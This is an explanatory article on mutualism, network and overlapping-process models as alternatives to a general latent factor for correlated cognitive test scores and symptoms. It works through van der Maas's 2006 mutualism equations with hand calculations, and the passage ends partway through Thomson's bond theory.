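# Mutualism and network models: explaining correlated measures without a common latent cause

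## Correlated measures and the explanations offered for them

Mutualism and network models are theories about why psychological measures correlate. People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on visual puzzles, although the two tasks seem to have little in common. People with insomnia also tend to be tired and sad, and *Fatigue as a moderator in symptom networks of insomnia, anxiety, and depression* (2025) describes the overlap of insomnia with anxiety and depression as extremely common. The usual explanation is a hidden variable behind the measures, such as general intelligence for the test scores or a disorder like depression for the symptoms. In a mutualism model, abilities correlate without such a variable because each supports the growth of the others during development. In network models of mental disorders, symptoms similarly occur together because they cause one another,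 as when a run of bad nights leaves a person exhausted.

It is hard to establish whether people work this way, because a hidden cause and a network of mutual influences can produce the same correlations.

### Correlation and partial correlation

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together across people. Let x be a person's distance from the average on one measure and y the same person's distance from the average on the other. Then, summing over everyone,

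r = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means no linear relation. If both measures are on a standard scale (average 0, standard deviation 1), r is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of one from the other. With r = 0.49, people who score one standard deviation above average in vocabulary score, on average, about half a standard deviation above average on puzzles.

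That figure comes from *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (Schmank, Goring and colleagues, 2019), which reports the correlations among 15 subtests of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used battery of ability tests, for 1,112 people. Vocabulary and visual puzzles correlate at 0.49. All 105 pairs correlate positively, with correlations ranging from 0.30 to 0.75.

A partial correlation is what remains of a correlation once other measured variables are held constant. For two variables with a third held constant, the formula is

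r₁₂.₃ = (r₁₂ − r₁₃ × r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))

The Hungarian battery also has a subtest called similarities, in which people explain what two words have in common. It correlates at 0.73 with vocabulary and 0.54 with visual puzzles. Holding similarities constant reduces the correlation between vocabulary and puzzles from 0.49 to about 0.17, so among people with equal similarities scores, vocabulary scores predict puzzle scores only weakly. But if cancellation, a speed test of crossing out target shapes, is held constant instead, the partial correlation is still 0.42. A partial correlation therefore depends on what else the researcher happened to measure. Scores are also held constant here only by statistical adjustment, not by experiment.

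### One factor behind many scores

The simplest model with a hidden variable has one factor. Each score is a multiple of the factor plus something peculiar to the test:

score = loading × factor + unique part

The factor is a latent variable, which researchers infer from the pattern among the scores and never observe directly. A test's loading is how strongly the test depends on the factor. Its unique part includes measurement error and any skill that no other test in the set draws on. The model assumes that the unique parts are uncorrelated with the factor and with each other.

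When all variables are standardized, the correlation between two tests is the average product of their scores across people. This product has four terms, and the three that contain a unique part average out to zero. The remaining term is loading × loading × factor², which averages to the product of the loadings because the average of factor² is 1. Two tests with loadings of 0.7 must therefore correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, the value that Schmank and colleagues found for vocabulary and puzzles. The factor accounts for 49% of the variance of each test and the unique part for the other 51%.

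If the factor itself is held constant, the tests are uncorrelated. Each test correlates at 0.7 with the factor, so the numerator of the partial correlation formula is 0.49 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0. Psychometricians call this local independence. Nobody can observe the factor, though, and holding another test constant removes only part of the correlation. If a third test also has a loading of 0.7, controlling for it lowers the correlation between the first two from 0.49 to 0.33. A partial correlation between two tests can therefore be well above zero even when neither affects the other, which matters a good deal for networks that researchers draw from partial correlations.

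### The positive manifold and Spearman's inference

Scores on different cognitive tests all correlate positively with one another, a finding called the positive manifold. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* (2023) notes that researchers have found it repeatedly in different cultures and populations. Hardly anyone disputes the finding, but researchers disagree about what it means.

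The English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, drew the first influential conclusion. He tested 123 people in all, among them village schoolchildren and the pupils of an expensive preparatory school, on how finely they could tell apart tones, weights or shades. He compared the results with school rank, with teachers' impressions of brightness and, for some of the village children, with a schoolmate's opinion of their common sense. At the preparatory school he obtained these correlations:

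| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

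Spearman noticed that the correlations fall almost without exception along each row and down each column of the table, and he called this pattern a hierarchy. A single factor would produce it. If every correlation is the product of two loadings, then classics should correlate more strongly than mathematics with every other subject, and always by the same ratio. The ratio is nearly constant for French (1.24), English (1.22) and music (1.24), but it rises to 1.47 for pitch.

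Spearman's second argument relied on a correction he devised for errors of measurement, which weaken correlations. He used it to estimate how closely the element common to pitch discrimination and music matched the element common to the school subjects. One version of his formula gave 1.04 and another 0.96. He averaged them to 1.00 and concluded that the two elements were the same. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, and the figures come from at most 33 boys, so the perfect result is partly luck. Spearman also found an exception. Two Latin exercises had an element in common that was specific to Latin, as two French exercises did for French, and the corrected correlation between the languages was only 0.86.

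Spearman inferred from all this that different intellectual activities correlate because they all depend on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Later authors often present this as the discovery of a single cause. *Investigating the Structure of the French WISC–V* (2023), for example, describes his factor as an unobservable variable that causes performance on every test. Spearman was more cautious in the 1904 text. His words in brackets allow for several functions, he declined to discuss what the function might be, and he asked for far more evidence before anyone accepted the result even as a general principle.

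### A summary or a cause

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of g, the general factor. Psychometric g, which the paper regards as well established, is the result of a factor analysis and indicates how strongly the tests correlate. Psychological g is a real property of people, such as mental speed or neural efficiency, that makes some people better than others at all kinds of tests. Spearman later thought of it as mental energy. Other candidates have included working memory and brain size. Many of the candidates clearly matter for intelligence, but van der Maas and colleagues found none that the field accepted as the single cause of g.

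*A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (2023) argues that research on the structure of IQ batteries routinely treats a statistical index as a cause, and that people forget which of the two is observed. The index is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance. Oskar Perron's theorem about tables of positive numbers guarantees that if all the tests correlate positively, this sum gives every test a positive weight. With 15 tests that all correlate at 0.49, the index carries 52% of the total variance, whatever made them correlate. Schmank and colleagues note that g follows mathematically from the positive manifold but is not a necessary explanation of it.

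*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) uses two examples to distinguish a common cause from a summary. Factor analysis of readings from a set of mediocre thermometers, taken at many times and places, yields a single factor, temperature, which causes the readings. An economic index also summarises many correlated numbers, but it does not make the companies behind it prosper. The same arithmetic can produce both summaries.

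The statistician David Bartholomew, a defender of latent variable methods, held in *Measuring Intelligence* (2004) that positively correlated scores give a prima facie case for a latent variable on which they all depend. But he conceded that showing the data to be what one would expect if g existed "leaves open the possibility that some other mechanism could have produced the correlation" (both passages quoted in van der Maas et al., 2006). Treating g as a cause of the correlations, rather than a summary of them, therefore requires ruling out other mechanisms.

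### Three ways to get a correlation of 0.49

The explanations fall into three families. In the common cause model, one real variable produces all the measures. Medicine has clear cases, such as the lung tumour in Borsboom's (2017) *A network theory of mental disorders*, which makes a patient cough blood, feel chest pain and run short of breath. With loadings of 0.7, a common cause gives a correlation of 0.49 between any two measures, as shown above.

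In another family of explanations, each test draws on many small processes, and two tests correlate because they share some of them. Edward Thorndike and Godfrey Thomson proposed this early in the twentieth century. Suppose each test score is the sum of 100 independent processes of equal weight, and 49 of them are common to both tests. The correlation is again 0.49, even though the model contains no general ability.

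In the remaining family of explanations, which includes mutualism and symptom networks, the measures act on one another. Under mutualism, for example, a larger vocabulary might help a child to reason, and better reasoning might help the child to learn words. In a toy model with two scores, each score equals an independent part of its own plus 0.26 times the other score. Once the two have settled, they correlate at 0.49. The correlation is much stronger than the influence that produces it because the influence runs in both directions.

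All three explanations can therefore produce the same correlation. They make different predictions about what happens when someone directly changes only one measure, for example about how puzzle scores would respond to a programme that raises vocabulary by one standard deviation.

- Under a common cause, nothing happens. Warming one thermometer in your hand does not change the reading of the others, although heating the room changes them all. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, treat the absence of direct causal links between abilities as a defining feature of g theory.
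- Under overlapping processes, the answer depends on how the programme works. If it improves only processes that puzzles do not use, puzzles stay where they were. If it improves only the shared ones, puzzles rise by a full standard deviation, and if it improves all 100 equally they rise by 0.49.
- Under mutual influence, puzzles rise by 0.26 standard deviations in the toy model. With more than two abilities the effect can also travel through the others.

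The same reasoning applies to symptoms. If depression is the common cause of poor sleep and sadness, a pill that only restores sleep should not change sadness, but if poor sleep itself worsens sadness, the pill should help with both. Fried (2015) argues in *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* that the common cause model describes depression badly, partly because insomnia can lead to fatigue and low mood and different symptoms have different risk factors.

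Real cases can be harder to classify. Borsboom counts appetite and sleep as directly connected because both interact with the biological clock, so disturbances of the two are likely to occur together. That looks at least as much like a shared process as like an effect of one symptom on the other. More than one explanation can also apply to the same case. Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) think all three may play a part in intelligence, in which case the useful question is how much each contributes.

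### What kind of evidence could decide

The predictions are about change, but most of the data are correlations from a single testing session. Such data show who scored high and who scored low, but not what would follow if a score changed. Kievit and colleagues point out that very different accounts of g can lead to mathematically equivalent patterns in data of this kind. A better statistical fit to one-time data therefore counts for little until one knows exactly what each model implies and where two models imply the same thing.

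Measuring the same people repeatedly gives better evidence of whether one ability helps another grow. If vocabulary helps reasoning grow, people who start with larger vocabularies should later gain more in reasoning than people who start out equally good at reasoning but know fewer words. Researchers use the term coupling for this effect of one ability's level on later change in another, and a common cause model without direct links does not include it. Time order does not prove causation, though, because good schooling could give a child a large vocabulary this year and better reasoning the next, even if neither ability helped the other.

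Experiments test most directly whether one variable affects another, because the experimenter decides who receives the intervention. Van der Maas and colleagues (2006) say that positive influences between abilities should ideally be shown this way, and Borsboom defines two symptoms as causally connected if an intervention that changed the state of one would change the probabilities for the other. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* (2021) warns that intuition is not necessarily a reliable guide to causes. This applies even to claims that seem obvious, such as that insomnia leads to fatigue. Experiments can still be difficult to interpret, because an intervention may change something other than its target. Therapy for insomnia may also lift a patient's mood other than through better sleep, and practice on a test can raise the score without improving the ability the test was meant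 to measure.

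## The mutualism model of intelligence, worked through

Suppose ecologists measure many small lakes on water quality, the variety of plants and fish, and other features, and find that all the measures correlate positively. A factor analysis would yield a general factor, and one could rank the lakes on it from good to bad. But ecologists already know that the parts of an ecosystem affect each other, which could explain the correlations without any single property that makes a lake good. Van der Maas and colleagues introduce their 2006 model with this comparison. They grant that the comparison is idealized, since real lakes contain a lot of competition and would not show a simple positive manifold.

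Their model treats abilities like species that benefit from one another. Better short-term memory, for example, helps a child develop better strategies for a task, and those strategies use short-term memory more efficiently. *Psychological Network Models*, van der Maas's later chapter in a Santa Fe Institute textbook, adds the example of babies learning to grasp objects. Each reach gives sensory feedback that sharpens the baby's perception, which improves the next grasp.

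### The growth equation

The model adapts an equation that biologists use for interacting populations, the Lotka–Volterra equation. For each ability i,

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other abilities j. The symbols have these meanings:

- xᵢ is a person's current level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is the speed at which it changes. A test score stands in for the level.
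- aᵢ is a growth rate. It determines how steeply the ability rises.
- Kᵢ is the limit that the ability would reach without help from the others. Van der Maas and colleagues call it a limited resource and think mainly of biological constraints, such as the size of the neural system that an ability relies on.
- Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help that ability i receives from ability j.

The growth rates, limits and starting levels differ from person to person, but the matrix M, which holds all the link strengths, is the same for everyone.

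The first term on its own gives an S-shaped curve. A small xᵢ grows roughly in proportion to its size, then slows down as it approaches Kᵢ, and stops there. The second term adds growth in proportion to the levels of the other abilities. Collecting the common factors makes the combined effect easier to see:

dxᵢ/dt = (aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ) × (Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ − xᵢ)

The ability keeps growing as long as it is below Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. The other abilities therefore act by raising its ceiling.

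### Where growth stops

Growth stops when the second bracket is zero, so that for each ability

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

With two abilities and links of 0.26 this is the toy model of vocabulary and puzzles from the previous section. With more abilities there is one such equation for each, and matrix notation solves them all at once:

x* = (I − M)⁻¹K

Here K is the list of a person's limits, x* is the list of final levels, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Growth rates and starting levels do not appear in the equation because they affect how fast a person reaches the final levels but not what those levels are.

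Since the final levels are weighted sums of the limits, their covariances follow directly. (A covariance is a correlation before one standardizes the two variables.) Let the limits be uncorrelated across people and let Ψ be the diagonal matrix of their variances. The covariance matrix of the abilities is then

(I − M)⁻¹ Ψ (I − M)⁻ᵀ

where the superscript −ᵀ means that the inverse is also transposed, with its rows and columns exchanged.

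To see why helpful links produce only positive correlations, one can write the inverse as a sum:

(I − M)⁻¹ = I + M + M² + M³ + …

M contains the direct effects, M² the effects that pass through one other ability, M³ those that pass through two, and so on. Rosell-Tarragó, Cozzo and Díaz-Guilera (2018), in *A complex network framework to model cognition*, interpret the series as a count of all the routes from one ability to another, with longer routes weighted less. An eigenvalue of M is the factor by which M scales a pattern of ability levels without changing the pattern's shape. The sum is finite only if every eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1, so that effects fade as they pass around the network.

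If no entry of M is negative, no entry of M², M³ or the total can be negative. The covariance of two abilities is a sum of products of these entries and variances, so it cannot be negative either. It is positive whenever at least one limit affects both abilities. The appendix of the 2006 paper also proves that, for a non-negative M, the condition on the eigenvalues is the same as the condition for stable final levels. So if abilities only help one another and their growth settles down, their final levels cannot be negatively correlated.

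### Sixteen abilities by hand

The paper's main example has 16 abilities, with every link set to 0.05. The limits have a mean of 3 (standard deviation 0.5), the growth rates a mean of 6 (standard deviation 0.5), and the starting levels a mean of 0.05 (standard deviation 0.01). None of these quantities correlate. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated this case, but because all the links are equal, it can also be worked out by hand. The arithmetic in the rest of this passage and in the one on sensitivity below applies their formulas but does not appear in their paper.

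Take first a person whose limits are all exactly 3. By symmetry all 16 abilities reach the same level x, and each receives help from 15 others:

x = 3 + 15 × 0.05 × x = 3 + 0.75x

The solution is x = 12. Three of the 12 points come from the ability's own limit and nine from the other abilities.

For a person with unequal limits, let K̄ be the average of that person's 16 limits. Averaging the equations over the abilities gives an average level of 4K̄. Subtracting this average from the equation for a single ability gives

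xᵢ = 4K̄ + (Kᵢ − K̄)/1.05

The links produce the positive manifold by multiplying each person's average limit by four while slightly shrinking the differences between that person's abilities. Each average is the mean of 16 independent limits, so its standard deviation across people is only 0.5/√16 = 0.125 at first. Multiplying by four raises this to 0.5, as large as the standard deviation of a single limit.

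The variance of each ability, 0.463, then comes from two parts. The part that all abilities share, 4K̄, has a variance of 0.25. The other part has a variance of 0.213 and correlates very slightly negatively between abilities, because deviations from a person's own average must add up to zero. This lowers the covariance of any two abilities from 0.25 to 0.236, so their correlation is 0.236/0.463, or about 0.51. The first principal component, a weighted index of all the scores, accounts for 0.25/0.463 = 54% of the total variance.

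This is within the range for real tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the first component typically explains 40–60% of the variance in human test batteries, and *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) gives 40–50% for the general factor.

The partial correlations are much smaller. When all 16 abilities correlate equally at r, the partial correlation between two of them with the other 14 held constant is r/(1 + 14r), which is 0.51/8.14 or about 0.06. A network of such weak direct connections can thus have correlations of 0.51. If only these two abilities existed, with links of 0.05, they would correlate at just 0.10. The other 14 raise the correlation because the two abilities also affect each other indirectly through them. Raising one ability's limit by a point eventually raises each of the other abilities by 0.19 points.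 The direct link contributes 0.05 of this, the 14 routes through a single intermediary contribute 0.035, and longer routes contribute the rest.

### How sensitive the result is

The value 0.05 is arbitrary, and the results depend heavily on it. With 16 abilities and equal links:

| Link strength | Average level | Correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 5.5 | 0.14 | 19% |
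| 0.04 | 7.5 | 0.26 | 31% |
| 0.05 | 12 | 0.51 | 54% |
| 0.06 | 30 | 0.87 | 88% |
| 0.065 | 120 | 0.99 | 99% |

If the link strength is 1/15 (about 0.067) or more, each ability gets enough help from the others to keep growing whatever its level, so all of them grow without bound and never reach a final level. For the first component to explain between 40% and 60% of the variance, the link strength must lie between about 0.045 and 0.052, but the equation does not restrict it to that range.

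The number of abilities matters as much. *Psychological Network Models* includes code for a simulation with 12 abilities and the same links of 0.05, and the formula gives a correlation of 0.27 for it. With 20 abilities the correlation would be 0.96, and with 21, growth would be unbounded. A larger network therefore needs weaker links. To produce the same correlations, it also has to operate closer to the limit, because the average of many independent resources varies less from person to person and needs more amplification. A network of 100 abilities would need links of about 0.0091 to produce correlations of 0.51, and would become unstable at 0.0101. This is awkward for a theory that does not say how many basic abilities there are.

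Van der Maas and colleagues knew about the unbounded growth. They quote the ecologist Robert May, who called it an "orgy of mutual benefaction", and say that simulations should avoid large values of M. They also cite work in population biology in which small amounts of environmental noise prevent this growth. Another remedy is to cap each variable at a fixed maximum, as in a model of exceptional performance that Rosell-Tarragó and colleagues compare with the 2006 equation. In that model, the correlations rise as the network becomes denser, then fall as more abilities reach the maximum and stop responding to one another. Even with a cap, then, the correlations still depend on the strength of the links.

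### Three simulated populations

The simulations in the 2006 paper compare mutualism with a common cause. Each simulation has 1,000 people with 16 abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues measured these abilities once, without error, after growth had stopped, and then analysed the scores as a psychologist would analyse real data.

In the first scenario, the abilities did not affect one another (M = 0) and the limits were uncorrelated. The correlations between scores were close to zero, and a model with no factors fit the data.

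The second scenario represented the g explanation within the model. M was still zero, but the 16 limits correlated at 0.5, as they would if a single property of the person, such as neural efficiency, influenced them all. The scores correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted well.

In the third scenario, the limits were again uncorrelated and every link was 0.05. The correlations were again close to 0.5, in line with the 0.51 calculated by hand, and a single factor again fitted, with large positive loadings for all the abilities. The published plots for the two scenarios look almost alike. A mutualism model with equal links implies exactly the same covariances as a one-factor model with equal loadings (about 0.71 here), so no refinement of the factor analysis could have distinguished the two populations.

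The result holds even when some links are negative. When van der Maas and colleagues drew the links at random, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.03, about 5% were negative and the positive manifold still appeared. It also appeared when they set many links to zero or let the links differ between people. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* likewise describes mutualism theory as allowing interactions that are sparse, weak or one-way.

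This matters because, as van der Maas and colleagues acknowledged in 2017, training in one skill often transfers only weakly, and mostly to related skills. But the links can't be both very weak and very sparse, because the total help each ability receives roughly determines the average level. In the main example, that total is 15 × 0.05 = 0.75. If each ability received help from only three others, each link would need a strength of 0.25 to keep the average level at 12.

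### Groups of abilities

A single factor is too simple for real test batteries. For example, verbal tests correlate more with each other than with spatial tests. Psychologists usually describe the scores with several correlated group factors, with g above them. Mutualism produces such a hierarchy if the links are stronger within groups than between them.

Van der Maas and colleagues divided the 16 abilities into four groups of four. They set the links to 0.08 within groups and 0.02 between groups, and kept the limits uncorrelated. Models with one, two or three factors no longer fitted the simulated scores, but a four-factor model did. The four factors were correlated, and a single higher factor, g, accounted for their correlations. The full hierarchical model also fitted (χ² = 93.2 with 100 degrees of freedom, p = 0.67). As the links between groups weaken towards zero, the group factors become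 independent and g disappears, as in Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences.

With these numbers, the positive manifold is fairly weak. The covariance formula gives correlations of about 0.25 within groups and 0.13 between them, and the first component explains only 20% of the variance, far less than in human test batteries. This weakness is due more to the example than to the model, since links of 0.10 within groups and 0.035 between them would give correlations of 0.51 and 0.42 and a first component explaining 47% of the variance.

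Rosell-Tarragó and colleagues studied the effect of the network's shape in the related model with a ceiling. They generated the wiring at random for each simulated person and kept everything else identical across abilities and people, so differences in limits could not cause correlations. Positive correlations still appeared. One factor was enough to account for them in a network of 50 abilities with links placed at random, while a network of 256 abilities with four clusters required four factors. In a third kind of network, where a few hubs had very many links, no small number of factors stood out. When the researchers let the limits vary as well, the average correlation fell. The positive manifold itself is therefore little evidence of how abilities connect, but the pattern of stronger and weaker correlations may contain some information about it.

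The psychologist Raymond Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence raises a different problem. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about new problems and peaks in early adulthood, while crystallized intelligence consists of acquired knowledge and continues to improve. On Cattell's account, people invest fluid intelligence in acquiring knowledge, so the influence runs mainly one way. Van der Maas and colleagues propose three ways to build this into the model. Fluid abilities could strongly influence crystallized ones but be only weakly influenced by them, the limits of crystallized abilities could depend on the current level of fluid ones, or crystallized abilities could have lower growth rates. Preliminary simulations suggested that each could make the two kinds of ability develop differently, and van der Maas and colleagues do not choose among them.

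### What makes people differ

Some simulated people in the third scenario are better than others at everything, even though the scenario has no g. The links are the same for everyone, so these differences come from the limits. By chance, some people have slightly higher limits on average, and mutualism spreads this advantage over all their abilities. When the links are unequal, a limit matters more if its ability helps many others, so the relevant quantity is a weighted sum of the limits.

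In the equal-link example, this weighted sum correlates perfectly with the first component, because a person's average score is exactly four times their average limit. One could therefore object that the sum is just g under another name. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that a sum of uncorrelated things is not a single underlying variable. Suppose one person has limits of 3.5 for four memory abilities, another has limits of 3.5 for four language abilities, and both have limits of 3 for everything else. Both average 12.5 in their final levels, half a point above the population mean, and both reach about 12.4 on the 12 abilities for which their limits are average. They have the same "general intelligence" for different reasons, and a neuroscientist who compared them would find no common biological property that accounts for it.

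The reply counts against the idea that g is one thing in the brain. Under the 2006 paper's account, researchers can still use g as an index, for instance to predict performance.

### Early scores and later intelligence

Van der Maas and colleagues use the logistic growth curve to explain several findings about development, although the positive manifold does not require it. They consider this developmental account an advantage over g theories, which have explained little about how intelligence develops.

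One such finding is that tests in infancy hardly predict adult intelligence. Nancy Bayley reported in 1949 that scores in the first three years of life had essentially no correlation with scores at 18. Later in childhood, the correlations with adult scores are between about 0.40 and 0.80. In the model, early levels depend on where each ability started and how fast it grows, and the limits have almost no influence yet. In the 16-ability example, a limit of 3 slows growth by less than half a percent at the starting level of 0.05. The final levels depend only on the limits and the links, so early and late scores are nearly unrelated. As growth continues, higher limits also make the abilities rise faster, and in the simulations the correlation between current and final scores climbed steadily.

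This explanation is plausible, but it does not favour mutualism over g. Van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation increases in the same way with correlated limits and no links, because the increase is a property of logistic growth. The explanation also assumes that growth rates and limits are unrelated. If fast growers tended to have high limits, early scores would predict later ones under either theory.

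The second finding concerns changes in the strength of g. Some researchers have reported that correlations between abilities weaken as children grow older, or are weaker among people with high IQs, an effect known as differentiation. Here the two explanations did give different results in the simulations. With correlated limits and no links, the first component only became stronger during development. With links of 0.05 and uncorrelated limits, it first became stronger and then weaker, without any extra mechanism. Van der Maas and colleagues attribute the peak to timing, because differences in growth rates lose their effect on the scores before differences in limits gain theirs. The peak also came later for simulated people of lower intelligence.

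The real pattern is unclear. A review of more than 50 studies found every combination, including many studies with no change, and John Carroll's reanalysis of 12 data sets found the same number of factors at nearly every age. Van der Maas and colleagues concluded that the safest reading was a short early period of strengthening followed by a stable g. They showed that the model could also reproduce this pattern if the links were 0.065 instead of 0.05. But with 16 abilities, links of 0.065 imply correlations of 0.99 among adults, as the table above shows. Van der Maas and colleagues do not discuss the fact that the links needed to match the timing make the correlations too high, at least when all links are equal and the limits keep the same spread.

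In another variant, some links strengthen during development while others weaken or turn into competition, for example because two skills require the same practice time. The number of factors then increases with age, and some abilities begin to decline after the main period of growth. *Towards a general modeling framework of resource competition in cognitive development* (2023) extends this idea to abilities that both help one another and compete for limited resources such as time. Its model still generates a positive manifold. According to *Psychological Network Models*, the work on competition unexpectedly suggested that such a system might tend by default toward extreme specialization in one ability, in which case ordinary, balanced development is what needs explaining.

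### Heritability

Twin studies put the heritability of cognitive test scores, IQ and g between 0.5 and 0.8. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Some researchers have taken these high values, especially the one for g, as a sign that g is a real biological property.

In the mutualism model a heritable g needs no general genetic influence. Van der Maas and colleagues let each limit be a weighted sum of a genetic and an environmental part,

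Kᵢ = cᵢGᵢ + (1 − cᵢ)Eᵢ

in which the genetic parts of different abilities are uncorrelated. If G and E have equal variances, genes account for c²/(c² + (1 − c)²) of the variance of a limit, so c = 0.5 gives a heritability of 0.5. (The paper gives the heritability as simply c², which does not quite match its formula.) Final abilities are weighted sums of the limits. If c is the same for all the limits, the abilities and their first component inherit the same heritability, although every genetic influence is specific to one ability. Van der Maas and colleagues note that this fits with the failure of genetic studies up to then to find single genes with a strong relation to IQ.

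Heritability also rises between childhood and adulthood. The model reproduces this rise if genes act mainly on the limits and less on growth rates and starting levels, because the limits matter more as abilities approach their final levels. The links between abilities neither require nor explain this assumption about genes.

Richard Nisbett and colleagues criticized the model for failing to distinguish genetic from environmental effects. In their 2017 reply, van der Maas and colleagues called this only partly true, since the model's limits include both. But they agreed that the model lacked an external environment that responds to the person, and suggested adding one, following the economist William Dickens. In his example, a child who is good at basketball gets better coaching and so improves further. Such feedback could also help explain the Flynn effect, the large rise in average IQ scores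 from one generation to the next, because it would amplify a modest change in the environment.

### The Jensen effect

A finding by the psychologist Arthur Jensen was harder for the mutualism model to explain. In a number of data sets, Jensen correlated the heritabilities of a battery's subtests with their loadings on g. The correlation was above 0.5, so subtests with higher loadings tended to be more heritable. This suggests that the genetic influence on test scores works largely through g. Other researchers have criticized the method, but van der Maas and colleagues accept that the result needs an explanation.

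Mutualism with uncorrelated limits does not produce a positive relation between heritability and g loading. Van der Maas and colleagues obtained one only by letting the genetic parts of the limits correlate, and they concede that correlated parameters undermine the idea of the model, since correlated limits are the g scenario. But they point out that the correlations can be small. In simulations where the links varied around 0.05, the heritabilities averaged 0.5 and the environmental parts stayed uncorrelated, genetic correlations between 0.01 and 0.09 were enough to give a clearly positive relation in most cases.

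In this model, however, even small correlations between the limits can noticeably raise the correlations between abilities. In the equal-link example, a genetic correlation of 0.05 with a heritability of 0.5 makes the limits correlate at 0.025. Without links, the abilities would also correlate at 0.025. With links of 0.05, the abilities correlate at 0.51 if the limits are uncorrelated and at about 0.60 if the limits correlate at 0.025, because mutualism amplifies whatever the limits have in common. The concession therefore makes the explanation a mixture, in which the links produce most of the positive manifold and a weak common cause contributes noticeably.

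The mutualism model may still be able to explain the Jensen effect. The 2006 paper mentions that the effect can also arise if the links differ between people for partly genetic reasons. In 2017, van der Maas and colleagues pointed to simulations by Kees-Jan Kan, in which an extended model with feedback from the environment reproduced the effect. They also noted that the tests with high heritabilities and high loadings are often tests of acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary. One would not expect this if the effect reflected a basic biological capacity.

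### What a high loading means

Researchers often try to work out what g is from the tests that load most strongly on it. If working memory has a high loading, for instance, it seems natural to think that working memory is close to the source of general intelligence.

Under mutualism, an ability can have a high loading on g either because it strongly influences the other abilities or because they strongly influence it. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated a network with link strengths from 0.005 to 0.08, in which the sixteenth ability had the strongest influence on the others. It had the highest loading on g. When they reversed the direction of every link, so that the same ability was influenced most, it again had the highest loading. This is because a loading depends on how much an ability has in common with the rest, regardless of the direction of influence. The direction matters in practice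 because training an ability that mostly benefits from the others would do little for them.

The correlations may also outlast the influence that produced them. Short-term memory, for example, is essential when someone first learns a skill but much less important once the skill is automatic. Two abilities can therefore correlate strongly in adults who no longer use one for the other. Van der Maas and colleagues use this to explain why brain damage can destroy one ability and spare another that correlates highly with it in the population. This also makes the theory harder to test in adults, because finding no current effect of one ability on another would not show that there was none in childhood.

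### What would count against the model

With 16 abilities, M has 240 link strengths, while a correlation matrix of 16 tests has only 120 correlations, so without restrictions the model could fit almost anything. Van der Maas and colleagues answer that theory or experiments can fix many of the links, and that the model produces a positive manifold even when all the links are equal. They did not fit the model to real scores in 2006. Ou, Hofman and colleagues later fitted the nonlinear equation itself to data on children's mathematics in *Modeling person-specific development of math skills in continuous time*.

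The 2006 paper names three findings that would be a problem for the model: a strong g factor in infancy, a correlation between early infant performance and adult intelligence, and, strongest of all, a variable that correlates perfectly with g. In line with the first, Gilles Gignac has argued that g is already stable from the age of three, when mutualism should still be building it up. He also thought it very unlikely that mutual influences would produce a pattern that one factor can fully describe. The equal-link model does produce such a pattern, though it needs very uniform links to do so.

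The third test has become less decisive since then. In 2017 van der Maas and colleagues proposed a combined model in which some abilities are more central than others, and wrote that a central ability such as working memory could correlate with g at close to one. A near-perfect correlate of g, which they had once considered the best evidence against mutualism, would then be compatible with it. Deciding between the two readings requires knowing whether the other abilities also help working memory during development, which correlations with g at a single age cannot show.

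## Overlapping processes and growing networks

In the mutualism model, a general factor takes years to form because abilities have to affect one another as they grow, but in the theory of overlapping processes it can arise during the test itself. Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist who spent decades arguing against Spearman, developed this theory from 1916, starting with dice experiments.

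### Thomson's bonds

Thomson called the shared elements bonds but never specified what they were. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) quotes his description of a bond as "some very simple aspect of the causal background". A bond might be an inherited gene, a piece of knowledge or a practised skill.

Suppose there are 100 equally weighted bonds, and a person's strengths on them are independent. A vocabulary test and a puzzle test each use their own random 50 of these bonds, and a person's score on each test is the sum of their strengths on its 50 bonds. Each bond in the vocabulary test has an even chance of also being in the puzzle test, so the two tests share about 25. If they share exactly 25 and each bond's strength has a variance of 1, the covariance of the scores is 25 and the variance of each score is 50. The correlation is then 25/50 = 0.5.

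The tests need not use equal shares. If one uses a fraction p₁ of all N bonds and the other a fraction p₂, they share about p₁p₂N, and

r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √p₁ × √p₂

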